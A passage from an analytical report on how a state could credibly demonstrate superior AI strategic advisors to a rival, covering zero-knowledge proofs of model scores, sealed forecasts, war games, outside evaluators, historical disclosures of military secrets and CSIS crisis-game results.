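B would still have to rule out cheating. A might have human strategists feeding moves to the system, or might have found a flaw in the simulation. The AI pilot in the DARPA contest had exact information about its opponent's position, which a real pilot would not have.

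A match also gives B a record of how A's system plans. B could study the moves for patterns and train its own system against them. If the match uses a map of the strait, A may be showing B its war plan. A match that more closely resembles the real war is more convincing, but it also reveals more.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lists the three properties it needs: an honest prover can convince an honest checker (completeness), a dishonest prover almost never can (soundness), and the checker learns only that the statement is true (zero knowledge).

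South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied this to test scores. In the strait, their method would work as follows:

1. A publishes a hash of its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. This fixes the model without revealing it.
2. A runs the model on an agreed list of questions.
3. For each answer, A produces a proof that a model with that hash gave it.
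4. A combines these into a single proof that the model got, say, 96 of 120 questions right.

B checks the final proof against the hash and the correct answers. A could save effort by skipping the last step and handing over every answer with its own proof, but South and colleagues warn that others could then use the answers to train a copy.

B can use polynomials to check the work without repeating it. Suppose A claims that two lists of a million numbers are identical. B treats each list as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates both at the same random point. If the lists differ, the two polynomials agree at fewer than a million points. With 2<sup>124</sup> points to choose from, B would miss a difference less than once in 10<sup>31</sup> attempts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses the same principle to check matrix multiplication, which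 makes up most of a language model's work. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, but a proof of the result needs only about two million conditions. Separate masking hides the numbers.

These proofs used to be too slow to be practical for large models. South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove one output of a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier proof system, took 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026*, a researcher's note on a talk given in May, puts the overhead at more than 1,000 times the work of running the model.

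By November the overhead was below 100 times. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, a prototype that its researchers built with outside academics. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system with an overhead of 41 to 50 times on a model with 32 billion parameters. The system does not hide the weights, which an observer could work out from about 19,000 of its proofs.

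| System | Parameters in the model | Time to prove | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one output | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

The hardware differs between rows, so the times are only roughly comparable. Wang describes a design meant to handle the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but FlashProve's 400 billion parameters is a safer figure for the largest model handled so far.

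At these speeds, a short test is practical. FlashProve's standard proof covers one token of output, which is enough for a "yes" or "no". If each of 120 questions came with 1,024 tokens of background, generating the proofs would take about 19 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip, and B could check them in a little over half an hour. Proving the total score while hiding the answers would take more time.

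A real advisor does much more than produce one token. It may reason for many pages, search through files and consult other AI systems. FlashProve's published speed is for requests of 1,024 tokens, and Solberg's longest proofs cover 16,384. Both systems also replace the original model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg's version and the original differ on the most likely next token around 14 percent of the time. For two newer models, the whole-number versions score less than two percentage points below the originals on two standard tests.

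Some methods save time by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, and includes one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. Sampling may suit a customer who wants to catch a dishonest supplier eventually, but it suits B less well because A needs to change only 12 answers to turn a score of 84 into 96. If A falsifies one layer out of 80 for each of those answers, and B samples 8 layers each time, B has a 28 percent chance of missing all 12 changes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* is faster still, verifying an output in about 12 milliseconds, but each proof includes some of the model's weights.

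A could realistically cheat by rigging the test, but not by forging a full proof. If A knows the questions in advance, it can train the model on the answers, so it should have to publish a hash of the model's weights before anyone writes the questions. A might also publish hashes for twenty mediocre models and prove a score only for the luckiest. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one will pass 64 percent of the time.

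The model's instructions are another weak point. A could put the answers in them if it keeps them secret, but if it publishes them, it has to leave out its secret intelligence, which may account for much of the real advisor's skill. South and colleagues concede that the test behind a proof limits how useful the proof can be.

The software could contain mistakes too. Researchers have proved FlashProve's protocol secure in Lean, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so B's engineers would want to write their own checker.

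Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. No state is known to have used one to deter a rival. The technique could be useful sooner if combined with sealed forecasts. A could leave all 120 forecasts sealed and prove only that at least 93 of them were right, so B would not learn which events A had predicted correctly. This should take far less computing than proving a language model's output, because the proof has to cover only the hashes and a count.

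### A trusted outside evaluator

A could also let an evaluator test its advisors in private and announce an agreed result. The evaluator could set open-ended problems, watch the advisors use their tools, and judge plans that no formula can score. This would cover more of an advisor's work than the other methods do, but B would have to trust the evaluator's report.

AI companies already give outside testers, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, early access to some models. But B has no reason to trust an institute that belongs to A or one of its allies, so the two states would probably need a joint body.

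In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) sketches a verification system for the United States and China. To check that both sides had declared their large training runs, a jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow, tamper-evident records of how each side used its AI chips, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for closer access if something looked wrong. Testing how well an advisor plans a war would be much more intrusive.

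Like Vaynman and Volpe, Daley warns that inspections can expose secrets. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. The inspections would have helped tell underground tests from earthquakes, but could also have been used for spying. The two sides never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A and B would face a similar argument over how many questions the evaluator could ask, since each extra answer would make B more certain and reveal more about A.

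A could try to cheat by lending the evaluator a better model than its leaders use, or by having experts secretly help the model. B could place a spy on the evaluator's staff or bribe someone who already works there.

Even an honest evaluator that reveals almost nothing can alert B to A's hidden advantage. Suppose it announces only that A would win a war with probability 0.75. B thought the figure was 0.5, so it now knows it has missed something and will look for it. A can limit the damage by getting B to agree, before B hears the result, to terms that depend on it, as in DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure.

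### What A's answers give away

Publishing a model's answers can be risky even if the model itself stays hidden. Suppose A correctly forecasts that B's cabinet will cancel a naval exercise. B will ask how A knew. If A had a source in the cabinet, B may find it. If A worked the answer out from public information, B may still waste months hunting for a spy, or it may realise that it is too predictable.

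A full set of opened forecasts is worse, because it shows B which of its decisions A can predict. B can then toss coins only for those decisions. A could reduce this problem by forecasting events in other countries, but then B could reasonably doubt that A predicts B's decisions equally well.

An advisor's answers can also help a rival copy it. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a 2023 Stanford project that imitated a leading model for about $600. That figure excludes the cost of training the Meta model the project started from. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one public ranking fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. He recommends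 giving the Pentagon temporary exclusive use of breakthrough models before their public release.

Distillation is a serious danger if B can question A's advisor freely or read long explanations of its advice, but a minor one if B sees only a short test. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so 120 of them carry at most 15 bytes, far too little to train a useful copy. By comparison, the Stanford project used 52,000 written answers. A should therefore not give B's diplomats an account to try the advisor for a week, since they could then question it freely.

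### Comparing the five methods

| Method | How far it convinces B | What it leaks | How much it might alarm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable outputs | Fully, but about problems remote from strategy | Little beyond the answer | Usually little, unless the answer threatens B's codes |
| Sealed forecasts | Well, if B helps choose the questions and enough events have settled them | Sources and B's predictable habits, if A opens them | Moderately, and more if they are about B |
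| War-game matches | Poorly in a familiar game, better in a surprise scenario | How A plans | Severely, if the map is the strait |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a score | Almost fully about the score, but no further than the test goes | The score and the general design of the model | Moderately, because B cannot look for limits |
| Outside evaluator | As far as B trusts the evaluator | Potentially a great deal, through the staff | Perhaps least, if the evaluator also reports limits |

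The last column is guesswork, since nobody has compared how frightening rivals would find these demonstrations. Forecasting foreign elections well should worry B less than sinking its fleet in a wargame with observers. A score alone could be unsettling for a different reason: B would know that A was strong but not what A's system couldn't do, and nervous leaders might imagine the worst. An evaluator could add that the advisor plans naval operations well but cannot locate B's missile submarines. That limit may matter more to B than the score.

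Sealed forecasts with a zero-knowledge proof of the total probably offer A the best balance. They reveal little, do not need an evaluator whom both sides trust, and give B a number to compare with its own forecasters' results. A could use an evaluator afterwards to answer B's questions about limits. Running the test once would be better than repeating it every few months, because B could extrapolate from a score that rises from 72 to 80 percent within a year.

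Even if B accepts that A's advisors are right 80 percent of the time and B's own forecasters only 70 percent, it must still judge how much that gap would matter in a war. The gap could raise A's chance of winning the strait from 0.5 to 0.75, or barely change it. No cryptographic proof can settle this, and A's own generals may disagree about it. A surprise match comes closest to testing it, so A has a reason to consider one despite the leaks and alarm it would cause.

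## History: secret weapons and superior intelligence that states revealed or hid

In the past, states revealed secret weapons and superior intelligence to their rivals through speeches, leaks, tests and parades, with no cryptographic proofs to offer. The rivals' reactions are some evidence of how B would react to A, although no past advantage closely resembles an AI advisor.

### Which secrets states will reveal

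Some capabilities work only while the rival does not know about them. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that revealing such a capability can still benefit a state in a long peacetime competition, whereas much of the academic literature assumes that states have little reason to do so. They also argue that two conditions help predict when a state will reveal one.

One condition for revealing a secret capability is that the state has another way to do the same job. A navy with three ways of finding submarines can risk losing one. The journal's summary of Green and Long's article describes such a capability as one that "can potentially be duplicated", meaning by its owner rather than by the rival. The other condition is that the rival would be slow to respond. A rival may need only days to fix a software flaw but decades to replace a noisy submarine fleet.

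| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival would counter it slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Hide it | Depends on the case |
| Owner has substitutes | Depends on the case | Reveal it |

Green and Long's 2017 article gives CANOPY WING as an example of a hidden capability. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed this electronic warfare programme in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington gave Moscow no hint of it because the Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness it targeted fairly easily.

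Washington made the opposite choice in September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet air defence radio messages to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The ability to intercept them was useful but hardly unique. Changing the procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the air defence forces were powerful enough within the Soviet bureaucracy to resist a major overhaul.

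In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long says that a state fighting a major war will use whatever it has. In a crisis, he thinks disclosure is of limited use unless the state can make its political gains permanent, because otherwise the rival can back down, fix its weaknesses and return in two years. This is less encouraging than the crisis model of Jensen and colleagues. If A used its advisors to scare B's fleet away from the strait this spring, A would need a signed settlement before B learned to hide its plans.

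### American tracking of Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. The United States wanted to be able to sink them in a war, and watching them also gave it good warning if Moscow was preparing for one.

The Submarine Force Museum describes one such operation, in which the American submarine Batfish followed a Soviet missile submarine in 1978. The Soviet crew often used active sonar, which gave away their position. They also came up to periscope depth twice a day and, on a rigid schedule, turned to check whether anyone was behind them. The Americans learned which manoeuvres came before a major change of course. The museum asks whether the Soviet captain would have been as predictable in a crisis or a war. The same doubt applies to forecasts by A's advisors if they depend on B's peacetime routines.

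In the 1960s the United States kept its ability to track Soviet submarines very secret. International Security's interview with Long gives two reasons: the United States had few other sources of the warning this tracking provided, and it expected the Soviets to be able to fix the problem fairly easily. John Walker, an American naval officer, and his associates spied for Moscow and gave the secret away. The Soviets then built missiles with much longer ranges and began keeping their submarines close to home, where other forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover some of what it had lost.

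By the 1980s American admirals were publicly discussing their recovered ability to find Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. They had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American detection methods. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective.

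In *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, Perse (1986) reviewed official American statements from 1970 to 1985 and found that they implied an intention to attack Soviet missile submarines throughout. Officials occasionally denied it, but Perse doubts that Moscow believed them. In January 1986 the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, stated the plan outright. According to a memorandum attached to Perse's study, this almost certainly did not surprise the Soviets, who had probably already taken whatever countermeasures they could. Perse's evidence is about intentions, so Washington could still have been hiding how well it tracked the submarines. But if the memorandum is right, the public statements of the 1980s may have changed little.

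Walker's spying may not explain the Soviet retreat either. The Soviets began reading American naval messages in 1967, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Ultra and Walkers*, and were testing a new submarine missile, the SS-N-8, in 1970 and 1971, according to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association. Missiles usually take years to design, so work on this one may well have begun before Walker's first delivery. In *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) agrees that improved Western tracking mattered in the retreat, but he also thinks that the Soviets had long preferred defence and that longer-range missiles let them act on that preference.

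American confidence in the 1980s may also have been excessive. In *The Third Battle*, a history of the submarine contest, Cote calls 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" for the American side but titles his account of the following decade "Acoustic Parity". If Soviet submarines were becoming about as quiet as American ones, the American lead was not too large to overcome.

The two American decisions fit Green and Long's rule well. The effect on Moscow is much less certain, because the evidence that disclosure worked comes mainly from Americans who favoured it.

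### Copying, and showing results without methods

Green and Long's two conditions don't account for copying. A rival that cannot counter a capability may still build its own, and so may other states that hear about it. David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the danger that technology will spread in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange that includes a reply from Green and Long.

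The danger of disclosure depends on what is holding the rival back. Disclosure removes the obstacle if the rival just doesn't know that something is possible. The bombing of Hiroshima, for example, showed every government that an atomic bomb would work. But disclosure does not supply missing factories or skilled workers, and American officials in the 1980s were counting on weaknesses in Soviet industry to be the obstacle.

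Holmes suggests that a state could limit both copying and countermeasures by revealing a capability without revealing details of the equipment behind it. He uses "capability" to mean the ability to do something, and complains that Green and Long, like many people in the Pentagon, misuse the word for the equipment itself. A state could, for example, convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a certain distance without giving them technical data about the missile, sensors or fire-control system. Holmes says the hard part of this partial demonstration is judging how much to divulge.

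Such a display can mislead its audience. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who noticed that Soviet warships looked formidable because their designers piled missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships looked unimpressive because they carried their better weapons inside the hull. An AI advisor has no visible features to judge it by, so a state that bought a great many chips might look stronger than one with fewer chips and better advice.

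A state can also mislead its rival about how a capability works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth, the technology that makes aircraft hard to detect on radar. In the 1980s a French intelligence source revealed what Western technology the Soviets were trying to steal. The Americans reportedly used this knowledge to feed the Soviets false technical information. Moscow seems to have learned that stealth was real without learning how to defeat it. In 1988 the CIA said it had no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth.

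A could try something similar by letting B's spies find a false account of how its advisors work. This might protect the advisors for a while, but it would be a bad start to a negotiation in which A needs B to believe its evidence.

### Stealth aircraft and the Homing Overlay tests

In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken (2020) considers what a state can gain by choosing when to reveal a weapon, such as deterring a rival or making it spend money badly. His cases include two American stealth aircraft, the F-117 attack aircraft and the B-2 bomber.

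The American government acknowledged in 1980 that it was working on stealth aircraft and showed the F-117 and B-2 to the public in 1988, when the F-117 had been in service for about five years. Mahnken (2021) describes the unveiling as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union, which had invested heavily in air defences and could not easily counter stealth. The article gives no figures for what the Soviets spent in response. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 for many other reasons, so it is hard to say how much the disclosure contributed.

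Secrecy also had drawbacks. Protecting the F-117 took extensive and expensive security measures, and people who cannot discuss or practise with a weapon may use it badly. Mahnken gives the example of the mitrailleuse, an early machine gun that France developed in the 1860s. The army kept the gun so secret that it had few chances to work out how best to use it, and the gun had little effect on the war with Prussia in 1870. A's admirals could have the same problem if only a handful of its leaders are allowed to see the advisors' output.

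Mahnken also discusses the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984. The first three interceptors missed, but in June 1984 the fourth hit a dummy warhead above the Pacific. The United States never deployed the system, but the test showed that one missile could destroy another by colliding with it. Mahnken points out that demonstrating a new technology can bring some of its benefits before a usable weapon exists.

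The test later became controversial. In 1994 Congress's auditors reported that the Army had planned to fake a hit in the early tests by setting off an explosion if the interceptor passed close to its target. They found that the Army had dropped this plan before the successful test, but had made the target easier to detect by heating it and turning it sideways. The effect on Moscow is hard to isolate because the Soviets were also reacting to the much larger missile-defence programme that President Reagan had announced in March 1983.

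A rival that learns one demonstration was rigged has reason to doubt the next. The same problem weakens Mahnken's suggestion that the United States could hint at breakthroughs it has not made. A rival might waste money responding to a false hint, but if it discovered the deception, it might also dismiss a true disclosure on the eve of a war.

Mahnken also suggests that the United States might benefit if competitors worried about the safety of their nuclear forces, since they would then spend less on conventional ones. This is in tension with the earlier argument about preventive strikes. A rival with such worries may spend more on protecting its nuclear forces, but it may also be quicker to use them in a crisis.

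### Japan's hidden strength in 1904

An AI advisor gives its owner better knowledge, so cases where one state knew more than another are closer to A's situation than cases about weapons. The clearest example is Fearon's account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia.

Russia and Japan both wanted influence in Korea and Manchuria. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia could almost certainly beat Japan. On 4 February 1904, the Japanese chief of staff estimated that Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. If the Russians put their chances at 90 percent, for example, and each side expected losses from war equal to 10 percent of what was at stake, Russia would insist on at least 80 percent of the stake and Japan on at least 40 percent, so no division could satisfy both.

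Japan had good reasons for its estimate. Its intelligence service was far better than Russia's and had given it a clear picture of Russian forces in the region. Its leaders also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army, which few foreigners had seen fight.

Japan wanted a compromise and made repeated offers during 1903, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions because they did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct this belief because the Russians would not have believed a simple announcement about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. Japan revealed nothing, attacked on 8 February 1904 and won the war.

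Britain is an exception in Fearon's account because, as Japan's ally since 1902, it knew much more about the Japanese army than other European powers did. Japan could evidently let a friendly government see its strength without revealing the war plan to Russia. Russia might not have believed a British warning, however, since Britain was also its rival.

Better information might not have prevented the Russo-Japanese War. Streich and Levy, in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905*, include a commitment problem among its main causes. Russia was finishing the Trans-Siberian Railway, which would let it move many more troops to East Asia. Japan therefore had reason to fight before the railway was finished, even if Russia had understood exactly how strong Japan was. Streich and Levy also trace the two sides' different beliefs to individual leaders, domestic politics and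 government institutions, as well as to secrecy.

A would be in Japan's position if it expected B to close the gap in AI within a year or two.

### The Gilpatric speech of 1961

In 1961 the United States revealed what it knew about the Soviet Union's weakness. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted for years about his long-range missiles, and many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead. Khrushchev was also demanding that Western forces leave West Berlin.

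Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that officials realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap was real but in America's favour. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House. By September, American intelligence had used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

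Gilpatric gave the fullest public account on 21 October, in a speech to business leaders in Virginia (*Address by Roswell L. Gilpatric, Deputy Secretary of Defense*, 1961). He said that the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as those the Soviets could use in that attack. He also said that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to accept the Kremlin's boasts, but he did not mention the satellites. Time's *Our Real Strength* reported that President Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech.

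The speech had more than one audience. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, from the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, Gilpatric said it was related both to Berlin and to talks with America's NATO allies. Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, later wrote that Washington followed the speech with private briefings for allies, deliberately including some whose governments it knew Soviet spies had penetrated, so that Moscow would hear the same message from its own agents. This helped address the problem of credibility, since a government is more likely to trust secrets its spies have stolen than a speech it was meant to hear.

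The Soviet government replied within two days. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, moved up his speech to the Communist Party congress. He told the delegates that the threat "does not frighten us" and that Soviet warheads were much larger than American ones. According to the same account, Kennedy saw how much Khrushchev relied on nuclear tests and decided he could no longer put off preparing for American tests in the atmosphere.

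The speech might have discouraged later threats, but the timing does not support the view, held by some people, that it calmed the dispute over Berlin. Khrushchev did not carry out his threat to sign a treaty that would have ended Western rights in the city, but he had dropped his year-end deadline on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke. The Berlin Wall, which went up in August, had already stopped the flow of refugees that worried him most. American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin on 27 October, six days after the speech.

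Others think that the speech helped bring Soviet missiles to Cuba a year later. Weapons and Warfare says the Soviets deployed them "to try to even the strategic odds" and traces the idea to a meeting of the Soviet Defence Council in February 1962. The October speech had shown Khrushchev that the Americans also knew how few long-range missiles he had, so he could no longer bluff. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba was a quick way to turn part of the bluff into a real threat. But Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he might have sent the missiles without the speech.

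A's advisors could show A that B is bluffing, which would put A in Washington's position. Telling B that A knows might end the bluff, but B would then need another way to get what it wanted. The Gilpatric case suggests that A should watch for B's response well after the immediate dispute is over, and that A should offer B something before B looks for a move like the Soviet missile deployment in Cuba.

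### American intelligence before the invasion of Ukraine

The United States again revealed what it knew in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. It wanted to deter the attack if it could, to unite its allies, and to stop Russia from inventing an excuse for war.

The disclosures began in private in early November 2021, when the CIA director, William Burns, flew to Moscow to warn the Russian government that the United States knew about its plans. In December US officials told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops. In early February they said Russia was planning to film a staged attack as a pretext. On 17 February the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, described the expected stages of the invasion to the UN Security Council.

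Russia denied that it would invade and accused the West of hysteria. French and German officials saw much of the same build-up but were less convinced than the Americans that President Putin would order a full invasion. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic. When reporters asked for proof of the staged film, the State Department offered none, because proof could have exposed how the United States had learned of the film. American intelligence had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003, which gave people a reason to doubt claims made without evidence.

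The American forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine was right, but it did not deter the invasion. Putin could learn from it that Washington knew his plans, but not that he would lose. President Biden had already said in December 2021 that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. American officials judged Putin's intentions much better than they judged how the war would go. Many expected Kyiv to fall within days, so Putin might have been encouraged if he had seen all their forecasts.

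Even if A can forecast B's decisions perfectly, B might still think it would win a war. To deter B, A has to show how its better forecasts would change the result, for example by letting A put its ships in the right place.

The disclosures may have succeeded in other ways. Western governments agreed on severe sanctions within days, and Russia's excuses for the invasion persuaded few of them. It is hard to say how much the warnings contributed, because the invasion itself was so blatant. The warnings could conceivably have made Putin delay or change part of his plan, but there is no good way to know.

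### The danger to sources, and to other states' confidence

The missing proof in February 2022 illustrates a common problem: a disclosure can expose its source. In work on nuclear intelligence, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that this risk to sources and methods keeps states from reporting violations they know about. They think an international body that can keep the evidence confidential can help.

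In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations of international rules often weakens the rules, because other states learn that violations are more common than they thought and feel more threatened by them. This contradicts the usual assumption that publicity strengthens the rules. Governments that understand this risk publicise only some of the violations they find.

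This second argument is about rule-breaking, but part of it may apply to AI advisors. If A announces that it can predict B's decisions, all other governments will wonder whether A can predict theirs too. Some may build their own advisors or hide their plans, including from A's diplomats. Telling only B would avoid much of this, unless B publicised it.

### What these cases cannot prove

A state that successfully hides an advantage leaves no case for historians to study. Suppose 100 states hide an advantage and ten of them end up in wars that expose it. If the other 90 secrets never come out, historians will see only the ten cases that ended in war, and may conclude that hiding an advantage nearly always leads to war.

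Successful deterrence is also hard to see. If B quietly drops its plan to seize an island after A's demonstration, people outside B's government may never know about the plan. Jensen and colleagues call the historical record uneven and prone to sampling bias, because most states hide or exaggerate their strength. This is one reason they used a formal model instead.

The cases here are also narrow. All but Japan's involve American disclosures to Moscow when both sides had nuclear weapons. Green and Long's own test is a detailed study of one contest between the same two rivals. It can show that their two conditions plausibly explain what American officials did, but not how often states with similar secrets made the opposite choice or whether those states did better.

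### Applying Green and Long's conditions to AI advisors

A probably has no substitute for advisors that give it a decisive advantage. If human analysts or ordinary AI systems could produce the same results, B would have the same advantage. Green and Long's first condition therefore favours hiding the advisors.

But the advantage may not last long. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic estimates that American companies are six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thinks the lead could be closer to 18 months if Chinese developers were not training their models on the output of American ones. These figures are for AI models in general, and a lead in strategic advice could be longer or shorter. A secret that will be worthless in nine months is less valuable than one that could last for years.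 Mahnken adds that a state should be more willing to disclose a capability if it can quickly make the next advance itself. For example, A could show B its current advisor if it already had a better one in testing.

The second condition, how quickly B could respond, gives A more reason to hide its forecasts of B's moves than to hide its planning skill, because B can spoil the forecasts by tossing a coin to choose its moves.

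Even an easy countermeasure may take a while to spread through a military. When the Batfish followed the Soviet submarine in 1978, the Soviets had been reading American naval messages for about ten years, but the submarine's crew still turned and surfaced on a schedule. One crew is weak evidence, but it suggests that captains at sea don't immediately change what they do when officials in the capital learn of a weakness. B's generals may also refuse to take a route they think is worse because of a coin flip.

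AI could shorten these delays. In its paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making undersea sensing improve ten times faster by 2030. Submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might then become easy to find within a few years. If countermeasures also improved that quickly, A could no longer assume, as American admirals did in the 1980s, that B would take ten years to fix a weakness.

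The table applies the two conditions to four things A might reveal. The entries are judgements by analogy, because no state has publicly tried any of this with an AI advisor.

| What A might reveal | Does A have a substitute? | How quickly could B respond? | What the conditions favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can predict B's military moves | Perhaps, if it has good spies | Quickly, if B's officers cooperate | Usually hiding it |
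| It can plan much further ahead than B | Probably not | Slowly, unless B can copy the AI | Depends on how long the lead will last |
| It knows that B is bluffing | Often, from satellites or spies | Slowly, if B has to build real forces | Revealing the conclusion but hiding the source |
| It has an advisor that it will soon replace | Yes, the new one | It matters less | Revealing it |

The last row looks like the easiest choice for A, because A is about to retire the advisor and so loses little if B copies or counters it. But, as with any demonstration, B may assume that A is holding back something better.

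## Experiments: crisis games with known and unknown AI capabilities

The 2023 CSIS crisis games put comparable people into the same crisis and varied only what they knew about their rival's AI capabilities. Historians can't make this kind of comparison because they can't observe how October 1961 would have gone if Gilpatric had kept quiet.

### The CSIS games

The players led Green State, which had a treaty with a small country, Orange State. Green's nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, had a maritime dispute with Orange. One group saw an estimate of how extensively Purple used AI. The other knew that Purple had AI systems but not how it used them.

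In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6. In the second, Purple fired missiles at two of Orange's bases and killed four Green advisers. Players then chose a military response and a part of Purple's military network to hit. In the third, Purple attacked airfields, ports and early-warning radars with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

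| | Players who knew about Purple's AI | Players who did not | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: mildest responses (level 1) | 10 | 4 | No, for the responses as a whole |
| Round 1: mid-level responses (level 3) | 14 (36%) | 23 (60%) | No, for the responses as a whole |
| Round 2: preferred target | Information processing and decision systems | Weapons | No |
| Rounds 2 and 3: perceived nuclear risk | Similar | Similar | No |
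| Round 3: military response | Limited strikes | Heavier conventional strikes | Yes |

In the third round, the informed players tried to leave Purple a way out, while the uninformed players argued that a heavy blow would end the crisis sooner. CSIS thinks the uninformed players used extra force to make up for not understanding how Purple's AI influenced its decisions.

CSIS interprets the mid-level moves in the first round as probing. The uninformed players wanted to know what Purple's AI could do, so they proposed more surveillance, although some worried that Purple would respond by deploying forces. The strait examples left out this drawback of ambiguity. If A keeps B uncertain about its AI, B may send ships and aircraft to find out more, and one of them may be in a collision.

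The second round gave weak evidence in the other direction, as informed players leaned towards attacking the systems that help Purple's leaders decide, partly to slow the crisis down. They were more cautious about attacking large data centres, which often share sites with civilian power and communications. The difference between the groups was not significant, but if it is real, telling B about A's advisors could also show B what to attack.

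### Why the games do not settle the matter

The largest problem is that the informed players learned both how much AI Purple had and that it was no better than Green's, since CSIS describes Purple's AI in their version as "known and balanced". Their restraint may have come from relief that Purple had no advantage. B would get no such relief from learning that A's advisors raise A's chance of winning to 0.75. It might give up the island, or it might attack before things got worse, and the games don't show which. CSIS recommends further games with different levels of AI, including games in which the rival has more.

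The sample was also very small. With about 15 players in each group, a standard test would detect a difference in a yes-or-no choice four times in five only if roughly 75 percent of one group and 25 percent of the other chose the same option. The study could therefore have missed fairly large effects in several of the comparisons where it found no significant difference. The one significant result may also be due to chance. CSIS reports six main comparisons, and six independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time if knowledge of AI made no difference to any of them. Players also discussed the crisis with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have influenced several players' choices.

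Purple was also scripted to escalate whatever the players did, so restraint could not succeed and force could not backfire. Real opponents misread each other. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. A demonstration of AI advice would have to work despite such misreading, which a game with a scripted rival cannot test.

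Finally, the players were thinking of the AI of early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. An official who has since seen AI prove famous theorems might react much more strongly to the same intelligence estimate, or might already assume that every serious rival has good advisors.

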